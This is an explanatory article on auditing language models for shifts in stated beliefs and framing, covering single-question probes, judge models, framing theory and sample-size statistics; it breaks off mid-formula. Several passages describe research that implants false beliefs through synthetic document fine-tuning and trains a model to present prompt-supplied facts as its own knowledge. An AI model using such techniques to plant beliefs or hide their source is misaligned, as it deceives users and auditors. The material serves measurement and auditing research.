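# Single-question probes and the detection of subtle framing shifts in language models

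## How a model's beliefs are audited by asking questions

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to answer users. This training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Developers often change the weights by releasing new versions, and businesses fine-tune models (train them further on their own material) for special purposes. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers also update models without changing their names. Any of these changes, or a long conversation, can alter a model's answers on subjects that nobody meant to affect.

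An auditor who wants to know whether a model's outlook on, say, immigration has moved will usually ask it about immigration before and after the change and compare the answers. The smallest version of this check is a single-question probe: one question, put to a model without earlier conversation, whose answer serves as a measure of what the model believes. (In much of the literature "probe" has another meaning, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.)

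### Why one question gets many answers

For the text it has so far, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software that runs it draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats. This drawing is called sampling, and because of it the same question can get a different answer each time. The main setting that governs it is the temperature. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the token's probability at temperature *T* is

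$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A model might answer a question with "yes" at a probability of 0.70 and "no" at 0.30 when the temperature, *T*, is 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes about 0.84 to 0.16, and at 2 it becomes about 0.60 to 0.40. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so an audit loses information about how probable each answer was. Training that lowered "yes" from 0.70 to 0.55 would not change the answer, but a drop of only 0.02, from 0.51 to 0.49, would.

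A model can answer the same question differently even at temperature 0, so two different answers don't prove that they came from two different models. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and a different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds and rounds numbers. When the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps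 before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought.

### Weights and context

A model's answers can change through training or through context. Training alters the weights, so its effect can appear in any later conversation. Context is the text available to the model when it answers: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents it has read. Context doesn't alter the weights, and its effect ends when the text is removed, although memory features can prolong it by carrying text from one session to the next.

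*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents belief change through context as a change from p(*y* | *x*, ∅), the distribution of answers *y* to a question *x* asked without prior context, to p(*y* | *x*, *c*), the distribution after context *c*. The paper reports large shifts in two models that were not trained between measurements. The stated beliefs of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4, from xAI, showed a 27.2% shift on political questions after only reading.

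A model's answer sometimes reveals whether a belief came from its weights or its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. The researchers then trained it to treat any fact in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge. With ten thousand training facts, the share of answers to simple questions that followed a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.86, though the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. An auditor who sees only answers therefore cannot count on them to show whether a belief came from the weights or the context, even though the two are mechanically distinct.

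### What "belief" means in an audit

"Belief" here means a pattern in what a model says and does across situations. Sutradhar and Roger use the word in much this way, for a model that behaves as if a fact were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Believe It or Not*. They say a model believes a claim deeply to the extent that it uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it under scrutiny and challenge, and represents it internally much as it represents things it learned in ordinary training.

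Some authors object to the word "belief". Levinstein and Herrmann, two philosophers, argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that a model can answer a question about its beliefs without consulting its internal state, because it only has to produce an answer that accords with its training. They add that the behavioural evidence is thin, since a language model's whole behaviour consists of text, whereas we can infer that a person expects the stock market to rise from what they buy as well as from what they say. They do not conclude that models lack beliefs, and treat the question as largely empirical. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) are more doubtful in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that whether a current model holds a given belief may have no determinate answer, partly because a prompt that seems to change a belief may only have set off role-play.

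An audit looks for a difference between two patterns, so it can go ahead without settling what underlies them. But if a belief is defined as a pattern across situations, the answer to one question samples that pattern in only one situation.

### A before-and-after audit, step by step

The baseline model is the model before the training or context being audited, and the changed model is the model after it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how training shapes opinions, shows the whole procedure.

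The researchers started with 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. They removed those with a purely factual answer ("What is the current immigration rate?") and kept those that call for a judgement ("Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"). They grouped the remaining questions into 11 topics and took 50 from each, 550 in all. They then sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, of at most 256 tokens each.

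OpenAI's GPT-4o then served as the judge model, i.e. a language model that scores another model's answers against a written standard. Given each answer with its question and topic, it classified the answer's stance towards the topic as support, neutral or oppose. Bhatia and colleagues recorded the probability the judge gave to each label, then averaged these probabilities over the five answers to each question and then over the 50 questions on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 92%.

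The comparison itself is a subtraction. For a topic *T* and a stance *s*, the drift between an earlier checkpoint *t* and a later one *t′* is

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

where *v* is the averaged probability of that stance. On immigration, a small Llama 3 model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, gained 0.38 in the probability of a neutral answer. The same baseline model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, gained 0.01 there and 0.15 in support. These figures measure stance. The score has no place for framing, meaning what an answer selects and stresses, and two answers that both count as neutral could differ a good deal in that respect.

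A subtraction of this kind also assumes that the training could have produced only this changed model. Training involves chance, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats each of its five training paths with two more random seeds and reports the spread.

### Three ways to score an answer

A judge model is the most flexible way to score answers, but it is simpler to make the audited model pick an option. Geng and colleagues had models choose between a supporting and an opposing statement, and also had them rate their agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. They counted movement against the model's initial position as positive, so a fall from 70 to 55 and a rise from 30 to 45 both score 15. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that fixed options can be scored more objectively than open answers. Scoring them also takes almost no resources, but the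 auditor doesn't learn what the model would have said in its own words.

If the software exposes the model's probabilities, the auditor can read them instead of sampling answers. Sutradhar and Roger did this to check whether their training had damaged the model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones. They gave it the text "Is *e* real or fictional? It is", with a name in place of *e*, and recorded how likely the model was to continue with "real" rather than "fictional", averaged over three wordings and three system prompts. Their score is the mean for 24 real entities minus the mean for 24 fictional ones, so 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. A score like this can show a move from 0.70 to 0.55 that answers sampled at temperature 0 would hide. The method works only if the answer fits in a word or two.

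When there are too many open-ended answers to read by hand, a judge model scores them. The judge's instructions matter at least as much as its quality. Slocum and colleagues asked their judge whether each answer agreed better with an implanted falsehood or with the truth, and dropped ambiguous answers. That rule is sensible for facts, but it would discard a good part of the evidence if the change were one of emphasis. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that a model marking physics questions had an average error of about 0.11 of the available marks when it had the correct solution, 0.19 when it had none and 0.36 when it had a false one. Changing the judge's temperature made hardly any difference. These numbers do not carry over to opinion scoring, but they are a reason to check the written standard before worrying about the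 judge's randomness.

Kaplan points out that a judge's constant bias cancels out when the changed model is compared with the baseline, because the judge applies the same bias to both. Kaplan's stated exception is a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. This exception is serious for framing, because a judge instructed to score only stance is meant to ignore framing.

### What "a single question" can mean

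Reports that an auditor "asked the model one question" can describe three rather different measurements.

A single-question probe may mean one sampled answer, which is what a user gets by typing a question into a chat window. One answer can't separate the different sources of variation. Suppose the baseline model supports a policy in 30% of its answers and the changed model in 50%. One answer from each will agree half the time, and 15% of the time the changed model will appear less supportive than the baseline.

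A single-question probe may use one wording sampled many times. *Value Drifts* took five answers per question; *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), a study of code, mathematics and multiple-choice problems, typically drew 1,500 per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. Repetition gives a precise distribution of answers to that wording but cannot show whether another wording would have produced a different distribution.

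A single-question probe may also mean one topic asked in several wordings. Kaplan writes each question in six paraphrases. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be correlated, so the statistical analysis counts all six as one independent unit.

The statistics behind this are in Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which splits the total variance of a model's scores into two parts:

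$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Here *A* is the score, *x* is the question and *ε* is the randomness in sampling an answer. The last term is the variation between answers to one fixed question, which shrinks when more answers are averaged. The term before it is the variation between questions, which resampling answers does not reduce. Wang studied ability benchmarks, where an answer is right or wrong, but the same decomposition holds for any score, including one for stance or framing.

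### Why auditors use single questions

Bhatia and colleagues limited their set to 550 questions because of the cost of judging. Even this modest design produces 2,750 answers for each checkpoint, and a judge model has to read every one. Kaplan describes questioning and judging as the dominant approach because it needs no access to the model's internals and so works for any model that an outsider can query. It also does not rely on the model's own report of whether it has changed, which Kaplan rejects as evidence because the altered weights produce the report too.

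Fixed questions also allow a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same items, and this makes the comparison considerably more precise. On HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant, if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. If the analysis uses the pairing and averages over repeated answers, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough. Conversations are harder to pair. Even if the auditor writes every follow-up in advance, each model answers the second question after its own first reply, so from then on the two models are responding to different texts.

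### Models with a known change

To test an audit, researchers need a model that has been changed in a way they already know. They usually make one with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that presuppose a claim, so that it comes to treat the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues start from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds, such as one where cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A language model proposes kinds of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), then ideas for each kind, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers mix 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which helps to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated answers. They then train Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict the text, as in its original training. The training material resembles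 published writing more than chat, so an auditor's questions differ from it in format. Because the method implants a claim, a detector that works on these models may still miss a change of emphasis.

Other kinds of training come closer to a change of outlook. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice and varied the subtly harmful share from none to all, to produce changes of different sizes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, then tested them with direct political questions, broader questions about worldview and a task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift was weaker on questions less similar in meaning to the training conversations, but the training still influenced behaviour on the gender bias task.

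## What a framing shift is, and what it is not

To detect a change that a stance score misses, an auditor needs a definition of framing that two readers can apply to the same answer with mostly the same result.

### The definition of framing

In a widely cited definition from the study of news, Entman (*Framing*, 1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote one way of seeing the matter. By "salient" he means more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. He says a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which singled out civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as their source, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

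A frame need not do all four, and many sentences in a text do none of them, so a coder has to judge the whole answer, including what it omits. A writer can make a point salient by its position, by repeating it or by tying it to a familiar symbol, and this draws attention away from other points. Entman adds that salience depends partly on the reader, because people notice what fits the ideas they already hold. An audit covers only the model's text, so it can show that the framing has changed but not that users would think differently as a result.

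A framing shift is a lasting change in how a model frames its answers on a subject. "Lasting" rules out ordinary variation between samples. For example, a model might open with air quality in six answers out of ten and with cost in the other four. Its framing is mixed, and a shift would be a lasting change in that proportion.

### Gains, losses and emphasis

Psychologists often use "framing" in a narrower sense. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose A. Another 155 people read about the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Under C, 400 people would die. Under D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that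 all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it is the same program as A.

This is equivalence framing, in which the presentation varies but the information stays logically the same. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar contrast it with emphasis framing, in which the content varies. Entman doesn't distinguish the two as sharply, and uses the disease problem as one of his examples.

Researchers disagree about which kind of frame deserves study. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports calls to abandon emphasis frames because their effects are hard to separate from those of related processes such as agenda setting. The counterargument is that politicians and journalists do much more than choose between equivalent wordings. In a review she co-wrote of political framing experiments, about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames.

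Auditors are mainly concerned with shifts of emphasis, but a change between equivalent wordings can be evidence of such a shift. Brugman describes an objection to the idea of equivalence: a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third do not, may be revealing their own view of it. If a model used to write that a measure would remove 15% of traffic and now regularly writes that 85% would remain, its framing has probably shifted even though the facts are the same.

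### A constructed example

The following example is constructed, and no model wrote the answers. A council plans to charge drivers £8 a day to enter the city centre. An auditor asks two models for a short briefing on the plan. The baseline model writes:

> Traffic fills the city centre at peak hours, and its exhaust is the main cause of the poor air there. The council plans to charge drivers £8 a day to enter, and expects this to cut traffic by 15%. A commuter who drives in every working day would pay about £1,800 a year, and the council is considering a discount for low earners. Residents will have to decide whether cleaner air is worth the cost.

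The changed model writes:

> A commuter who drives into the city centre every working day would pay about £1,800 a year under the council's plan to charge drivers £8 a day. The council is considering a discount for low earners. It expects the charge to cut traffic by 15%. Traffic fills the centre at peak hours, and its exhaust is the main cause of the poor air there. Residents will have to decide whether the cost is fair to drivers.

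Both briefings contain the same facts and neither takes a side. They differ on all four of the things a frame can do:

| | Baseline model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Congestion and poor air | Cost to commuters |
| Cause | Traffic | The charge |
| Standard of judgement | Whether the air improves enough to justify the cost | Whether drivers are treated fairly |
| Remedy | The charge | The discount |

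Suppose the auditor instead asks, "Do you support the charge?" Both models reply, in identical words, that they don't take sides on local policy and that residents disagree about it. An auditor who relied on this single-question probe would report no change, because the reply is too short to include the choices that distinguish the two briefings.

### Telling a framing shift from other changes

Real training will rarely isolate a change in framing this neatly, so the auditor has to check whether anything else has changed.

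To check whether the facts have changed, the auditor can list the checkable claims in both answers and compare them. If the changed model now puts the fall in traffic at 5%, its facts have changed. If the claim is missing, the auditor needs to ask the changed model for the figure in a new conversation. If it still gives 15%, it has kept the fact but now leaves it out of its answer, which is a matter of framing.

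Stance is easier to check than framing, using a judge model and the labels that Bhatia and colleagues used. When stance and framing shift together, comparing only answers with the same stance label shows whether the framing changed beyond the change in stance.

An auditor can detect a change of confidence by asking both models how likely the charge is to cut traffic by at least 10%. If the baseline model's estimate is 80% and the changed model's is 50%, the changed model is less confident that the charge would have this effect. It may then give the effect less space in its answers, but the lower estimate would explain why.

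The remaining possibility is that the two answers differ only in style, such as length, tone, layout or use of bullet points. To check this, the auditor can have both answers rewritten in the same plain style and at the same length, with every claim kept in its original order, and then identify the problem each one describes. If the difference disappears, it was only one of style. In the city-charge example it would remain, because the rewritten briefings would still open with different problems and close with different standards of judgement.

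### The framing of the question

A model's answers also depend on how the user frames the question, which is separate from how the model frames its answers. People's answers depend on the question's framing too. Entman cites survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

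In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured this susceptibility in nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They collected short texts from law, finance and medicine, each with a right answer settled by experts, and varied only the question. In one text, someone who wants to sue a national chain in small claims court asks which of its offices to name. The right category is "courts".

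The researchers introduced the framing at three levels. At the root level, the question suggests an answer ("Is this a consumer question?"). At the propositional level, the question comes with a reason that points towards an answer, such as the person's dissatisfaction with a store that has closed, but is itself neutral if its format allows. The global level combines the two, giving the reason first and then a leading question.

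The models answered 55–62% of neutral four-option questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 70–90% when the framing favoured the right option and was 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one, below the neutral score for all but two of the models. The leading question caused most of the drop. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 85.2% when a misleading reason accompanied a neutral question, 27.5% when the question itself was misleading, and 35.2% with both.

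The models were much less consistent than their averages suggest. On yes-or-no questions they averaged between 52.4% and 61.0%, but no model answered every version of the questions correctly for any text. That is a strict standard, since each text had at least 54 versions. On multiple-choice questions, the models got every version right for between 1.4% and 35.2% of texts.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, each model could write at most 8 tokens on a yes-or-no question and 16 on a multiple-choice one. The results therefore show how often a suggestion changes a short answer, not what a model would stress in a briefing of its own. Training could make a model easier to lead without changing its briefings, or the reverse. To measure produced framing, an auditor should give both models the same neutral request. A leading question such as "Why is the charge unfair to drivers?" would impose a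 frame on both models and might well hide the difference between them.

### Ways to score the framing of an answer

The traditional instrument is a coding sheet, a list of frames with definitions that human readers apply to each text. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, made one for American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two coders read 100 articles, described each frame they found by Entman's four elements, and arrived at seven frames. They then labelled 100 articles for the presence of each. After two rounds they agreed on 95.14% of the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

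$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement, so the raw percentage overstates the coders' reliability, although 0.84 is still high.

Generative language models did consistently worse than the human coders in this study, and in some cases worse than smaller models trained on labelled articles. An auditor who gives the sheet to a judge model should therefore have people check a sample of its labels. The coding rule is a bigger problem for detecting subtle shifts, because Kunjar and colleagues counted a frame as present if it occurred at least once in an article. Under that rule the two city-charge briefings could score the same, since both mention poor air and the cost to commuters. An audit sheet also needs to record which problem comes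 first, how much space it gets and which standard the answer ends on.

A simpler sheet has a single entry, framed or not framed. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) used it on 15,499 news summaries from 27 systems, with three OpenAI models voting on each summary. For example, one human-written summary reports a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a system's summary of the same article uses the phrase "growing scandal". The vote agreed with expert labels at a kappa of 0.616, and the experts found framing in 16.3% of the summaries they checked that the models had labelled unframed. This kind of score can show that a model has begun to frame what it used to report plainly, but not that it has moved from one frame to another. Both city-charge briefings, for instance, would probably count as framed.

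Most of these methods, except *Framing QA*, come from work on news. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) has models write headlines, sorts them into 15 general frames such as economics, morality, and health and safety, and reports how often each occurs. Short news formats like headlines are useful to auditors because they have room for only one or two points, so the model has to choose. Asking for a headline about the city charge could distinguish the two models better than presence coding of their full briefings, but it would miss anything that appears only in longer text, such as the standard of judgement in a closing sentence.

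#### Pairwise comparison

A judge model can also read two answers side by side and score how they differ. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) did this for answers about invented violations of international law, using pairs of prompts that were identical except that the aggressor and the target had swapped names. The judge gave each pair of answers 0 to 3 points on five dimensions. The "framing" dimension covers loaded versus neutral language, which is narrower than Entman's concept of framing. Two other dimensions, assignment of responsibility and use of legal standards, correspond to his cause and moral judgement. None corresponds to remedy, so an auditor using the scheme would have to add it.

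The study compares one model's answers to two prompts, while an audit compares two models' answers to one prompt, so the study's precautions carry over to audits better than its numbers do. Because judges can favour an answer for its position, the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. They also repeated part of the scoring with the country names hidden, used a second judge model, and had two people score 50 pairs independently. Instead of country names, an audit would hide which model wrote which answer.

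Abboud and colleagues also found that rewording only the opening sentence of a prompt produced substantial differences between the answers. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points on a scale that runs to 15. A judge asked to find differences between two long answers will nearly always find some. An auditor therefore needs the score for two answers from the baseline model before interpreting the score for an answer from the baseline model and one from the changed model. Some dimensions were also more informative than others. Differences in depth of argument were common even between fictional countries, while differences that depended on which real countries were involved appeared mostly in framing and attribution.

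A difference score doesn't show the direction of a shift. If the changed model stressed cost more than the baseline model in one pair and less in the next, the average would be the same as if both pairs had shifted the same way. Abboud and colleagues had their judge name the country that each inconsistency favoured. In the city-charge case, the judge would name the consideration that each briefing emphasises.

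#### Word counts and scored essays

Counting words is easy and exactly repeatable. The *Pakistani Languages* study, for instance, also extracts the people, countries and organisations named in headlines, as a sign of whom a model emphasises. But a plain count doesn't capture word order or grammar. Kunjar and colleagues give the example of "we are supportive of AI in education" and the same sentence with "not" inserted, which have almost the same words but opposite meanings. The city-charge briefings also use nearly the same words. Entman similarly criticised coders who add up positive and negative statements, because the totals treat every statement as equally prominent.

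Another approach is to have the model write an essay and then score the essay's position. *PRISM* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2024) had 21 models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about economic and social views. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how much each essay agreed with its statement, or labelled it as neutral or a refusal. Its ratings matched human judgements 88.6% of the time. The models refused about 1% of the essay requests, compared with 13% of direct requests to rate a statement. Those models are now old, so the refusal rates may not hold for current ones.

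The essays contain plenty of framing, but the score doesn't capture it because Azzopardi and Moshfeghi measured stance. Their method would rate both city-charge briefings as neutral. An auditor who already has such essays from before and after a change could rescore them with a coding sheet or in pairs, without asking the model any more questions.

### Hard cases

If the two briefings differed only in sentence order and ended the same way, the difference could still be a framing shift on Entman's account, because placement affects salience. But under the scoring rules in *Poli-Bias*, structural differences score zero if they do not alter how either country is treated. Both positions make sense, since some orderings are arbitrary. To classify a particular case, the auditor can show each briefing to readers who have not seen the other and ask them what problem it describes. If the two groups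 name different problems, such as congestion and cost, the order has changed the framing. If they name the same problem, the change is better classed as style, even if it recurs in every sample.

A new default assumption is harder to spot because it may never appear as a claim. The baseline model might treat road space as scarce and describe the charge as a price for using it, while the changed model might treat free driving as normal and describe the charge as something taken away. Entman gives an example from the debate before the 1991 Gulf War. American news coverage was divided between two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, and a score for balance between the two remedies would have missed that omission.

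To classify such a change, the auditor can write the assumption out as a sentence and ask both models about it. If the changed model's answer is that drivers are entitled to free access and the baseline model's answer is that they are not, the models disagree about a claim, and the change goes beyond framing. If both models' answers describe the entitlement as disputed, but only the changed model's briefings assume it, the change is one of framing. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which works by presupposition, could produce either result.

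Hedging on only one side can reflect either framing or confidence. The changed model might write that the charge "may, according to the council" reduce traffic, but that commuters "will" pay £1,800. Abboud and colleagues count this pattern as a moderate inconsistency, worth 2 points out of 3, when a model states a violation plainly for one country and hedges it for the other. In a before-and-after audit, the auditor first has to rule out that the changed model hedges more because it has become less confident about traffic. The auditor can do this by asking both models for the probability of each hedged claim. If they give the same estimate for traffic, the added hedging doesn't reflect greater doubt about the claim and counts as framing.

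## Sensitivity, false alarms and the number of answers needed

Once an auditor can label the framing of one answer, they can detect a shift by counting labels. In the city charge example, a briefing is "marked" if it presents the cost to commuters as the main problem. If 10% of the baseline model's briefings are marked and 15% of the changed model's are, an auditor who reads a few briefings from each model will probably not notice the shift.

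### Sensitivity and false alarms

The sensitivity of a test is the probability that it flags a shift when there is one. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a shift when there is none. Judging a test requires both rates, because a test can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every model, or a 0% false-alarm rate by flagging none. If a developer reports that an auditing agent caught 80% of altered models, we also need to know what share of unaltered models it flagged.

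Suppose the auditor requests one briefing from each model and flags a shift if the baseline model's briefing is unmarked and the changed model's is marked. If the framing has shifted, the test flags it with probability 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5%, which is its sensitivity. If training did not change the framing, both models write marked briefings 10% of the time, and the false-alarm rate is 0.90 × 0.10 = 9%. An auditor who began with even odds on a shift should put the probability at 60% after a flag and 49% after no flag, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the framing stayed the same.

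The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as "no shift". *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats monitoring a commercial model as a choice between two hypotheses, that its parameters have changed or that they have not, so an alarm is false only if the parameters are unchanged. A framing audit needs a broader definition of "no shift". If extra training in arithmetic changes a model's parameters but not how it frames the city charge, an alarm about its framing is false. An auditor who only tests the baseline model against itself will therefore tend to underestimate the false-alarm rate. Comparing the baseline with a model trained on unrelated material is better, because such training can also change the length, tone and vocabulary of answers.

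### How many answers a small shift needs

With more answers, the auditor can compare the two proportions of marked briefings. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' rates of marked answers, and *p̄* is their average. The auditor chooses *α*, the acceptable false-alarm rate, and 1 − *β*, the sensitivity, which statisticians call power. Each *z* is a value from the normal distribution. It is 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of 5% in a test for a change in either direction, and 0.84 for a sensitivity of 80%. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the formula gives about 686 answers per model.

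The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so the cost climbs quickly as shifts get smaller:

| Marked answers, baseline model | Marked answers, changed model | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,841 |

An auditor who stops at 100 answers per model has about a 19% chance of detecting the rise to 15%. With 250 answers, the number that *Value Drifts* collected on each topic, the chance is about 39%. Even that figure assumes the answers are independent, whereas *Value Drifts* took five answers to each of 50 questions.

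Testing more subjects raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at a 5% false-alarm rate and nothing has shifted, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests lowers that chance to about 5%, but each subject then needs about 1,300 answers per model instead of 686.

If a model's true rate of marked answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 answers, this chance is 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so a result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A model with that rate would produce about 30,000 marked answers in a million conversations on the subject. After 0 in 5, the true rate could be as high as 45% by the same 5% threshold.

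### What repetition cannot average away

An auditor who sends one request 686 times can use the formula unchanged, but the result will apply only to that request. Most audits are meant to support a broader claim, e.g. that the model's outlook on transport policy has changed. Wang splits the variance into a part between questions and a part between answers to the same question. That split also applies here, but the part between questions combines differences in topic with differences in wording.

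Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula that separates them, built on an older theory of measurement in psychology. With a single judge model and a single temperature, it reduces to roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{topic}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{topic}\times\text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{NVR}$$

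The auditor asks about *N* topics, words each question in *V* ways, and collects *R* answers to each wording. The topic-by-wording term covers wordings that have an unusual effect on only one topic. Repeating a question increases only *R*, which appears only in the last term.

Suppose each answer scores 1 if it is marked and 0 if it is not, and the variance is 0.03 between topics, 0.01 between wordings (both wording terms together) and 0.21 between samples. As an estimate of the model's overall rate, one answer to one question then has a standard deviation of 0.50. Averaging ten answers to the same question reduces this to 0.25, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.21. Collecting more answers to that question cannot reduce it below 0.20.

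Variation between topics counts as error only if the claim extends beyond the topics tested. An auditor who cares only about the city charge can ignore it. In a before-and-after audit, the same split applies to the difference between the two models' scores, as Wang notes for paired comparisons. Any effect that a topic or wording has equally on both models cancels out, leaving only unevenness in the shift itself, for example if training changed the framing of road charges but not of bus fares.

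Each source's share of the variance differs greatly between tasks. Messing measured the shares on 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark in which judge models decide whether answers are safe. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone and repeated sampling each contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions, and the three terms involving wording together made up 2.7%. Neither task involves framing. In a framing audit that compares two models, a judge's general strictness would cancel out, as Kaplan pointed out, but its disagreements with other judges about particular items might not, because the two models' answers to an item differ.

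Sampling matters more when the model writes freely. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10.56% and 33.70% of the total variance to differences among one model's answers to the same prompt. The paper warns that many published comparisons based on single answers may reflect sampling noise. These percentages may include some variation from server load and unannounced updates, which the study's design could not separate from sampling. Creative tasks probably resemble policy briefings more than multiple-choice questions do, but the percentages are not estimates of sampling variation in framing.

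Setting the temperature to 0 does not solve this problem. In *Beyond the Singular* (2025), the benchmark scores of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, at temperature 0 differed from its scores with 50 sampled answers per question by 3.4 points on one test and 4.2 on another. A framing that appears in 15% of sampled answers could be absent at temperature 0.

New wordings of one question add less information the more strongly their answers are correlated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined a set of mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points over repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. Templates explained about three quarters of the variance in success, so a tenth variant of the same template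 added little information. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, drawing 40 tasks from just eight sources made almost no difference, because tasks from the same source were barely correlated. An auditor can't know in advance how correlated the answers to a set of framing questions will be, and has to estimate this from a pilot.

Ignoring these sources of error raises the false-alarm rate as well as lowering precision. In Messing's safety and political-ideology tasks, standard errors computed in the usual way were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. If an auditor compared two models using standard errors that were too small by this much, and the models shared none of the missing error, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would have an actual rate of 36–56%. Collecting more items with the same prompt and judge narrows the interval around the score without reducing the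 error from the prompt and judge, so the interval misses the true value more often.

### Several questions about one subject

Survey researchers have long dealt with single questions that measure an opinion badly. They describe the quality of a question by its reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between respondents. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* questions, each with reliability *ρ*:

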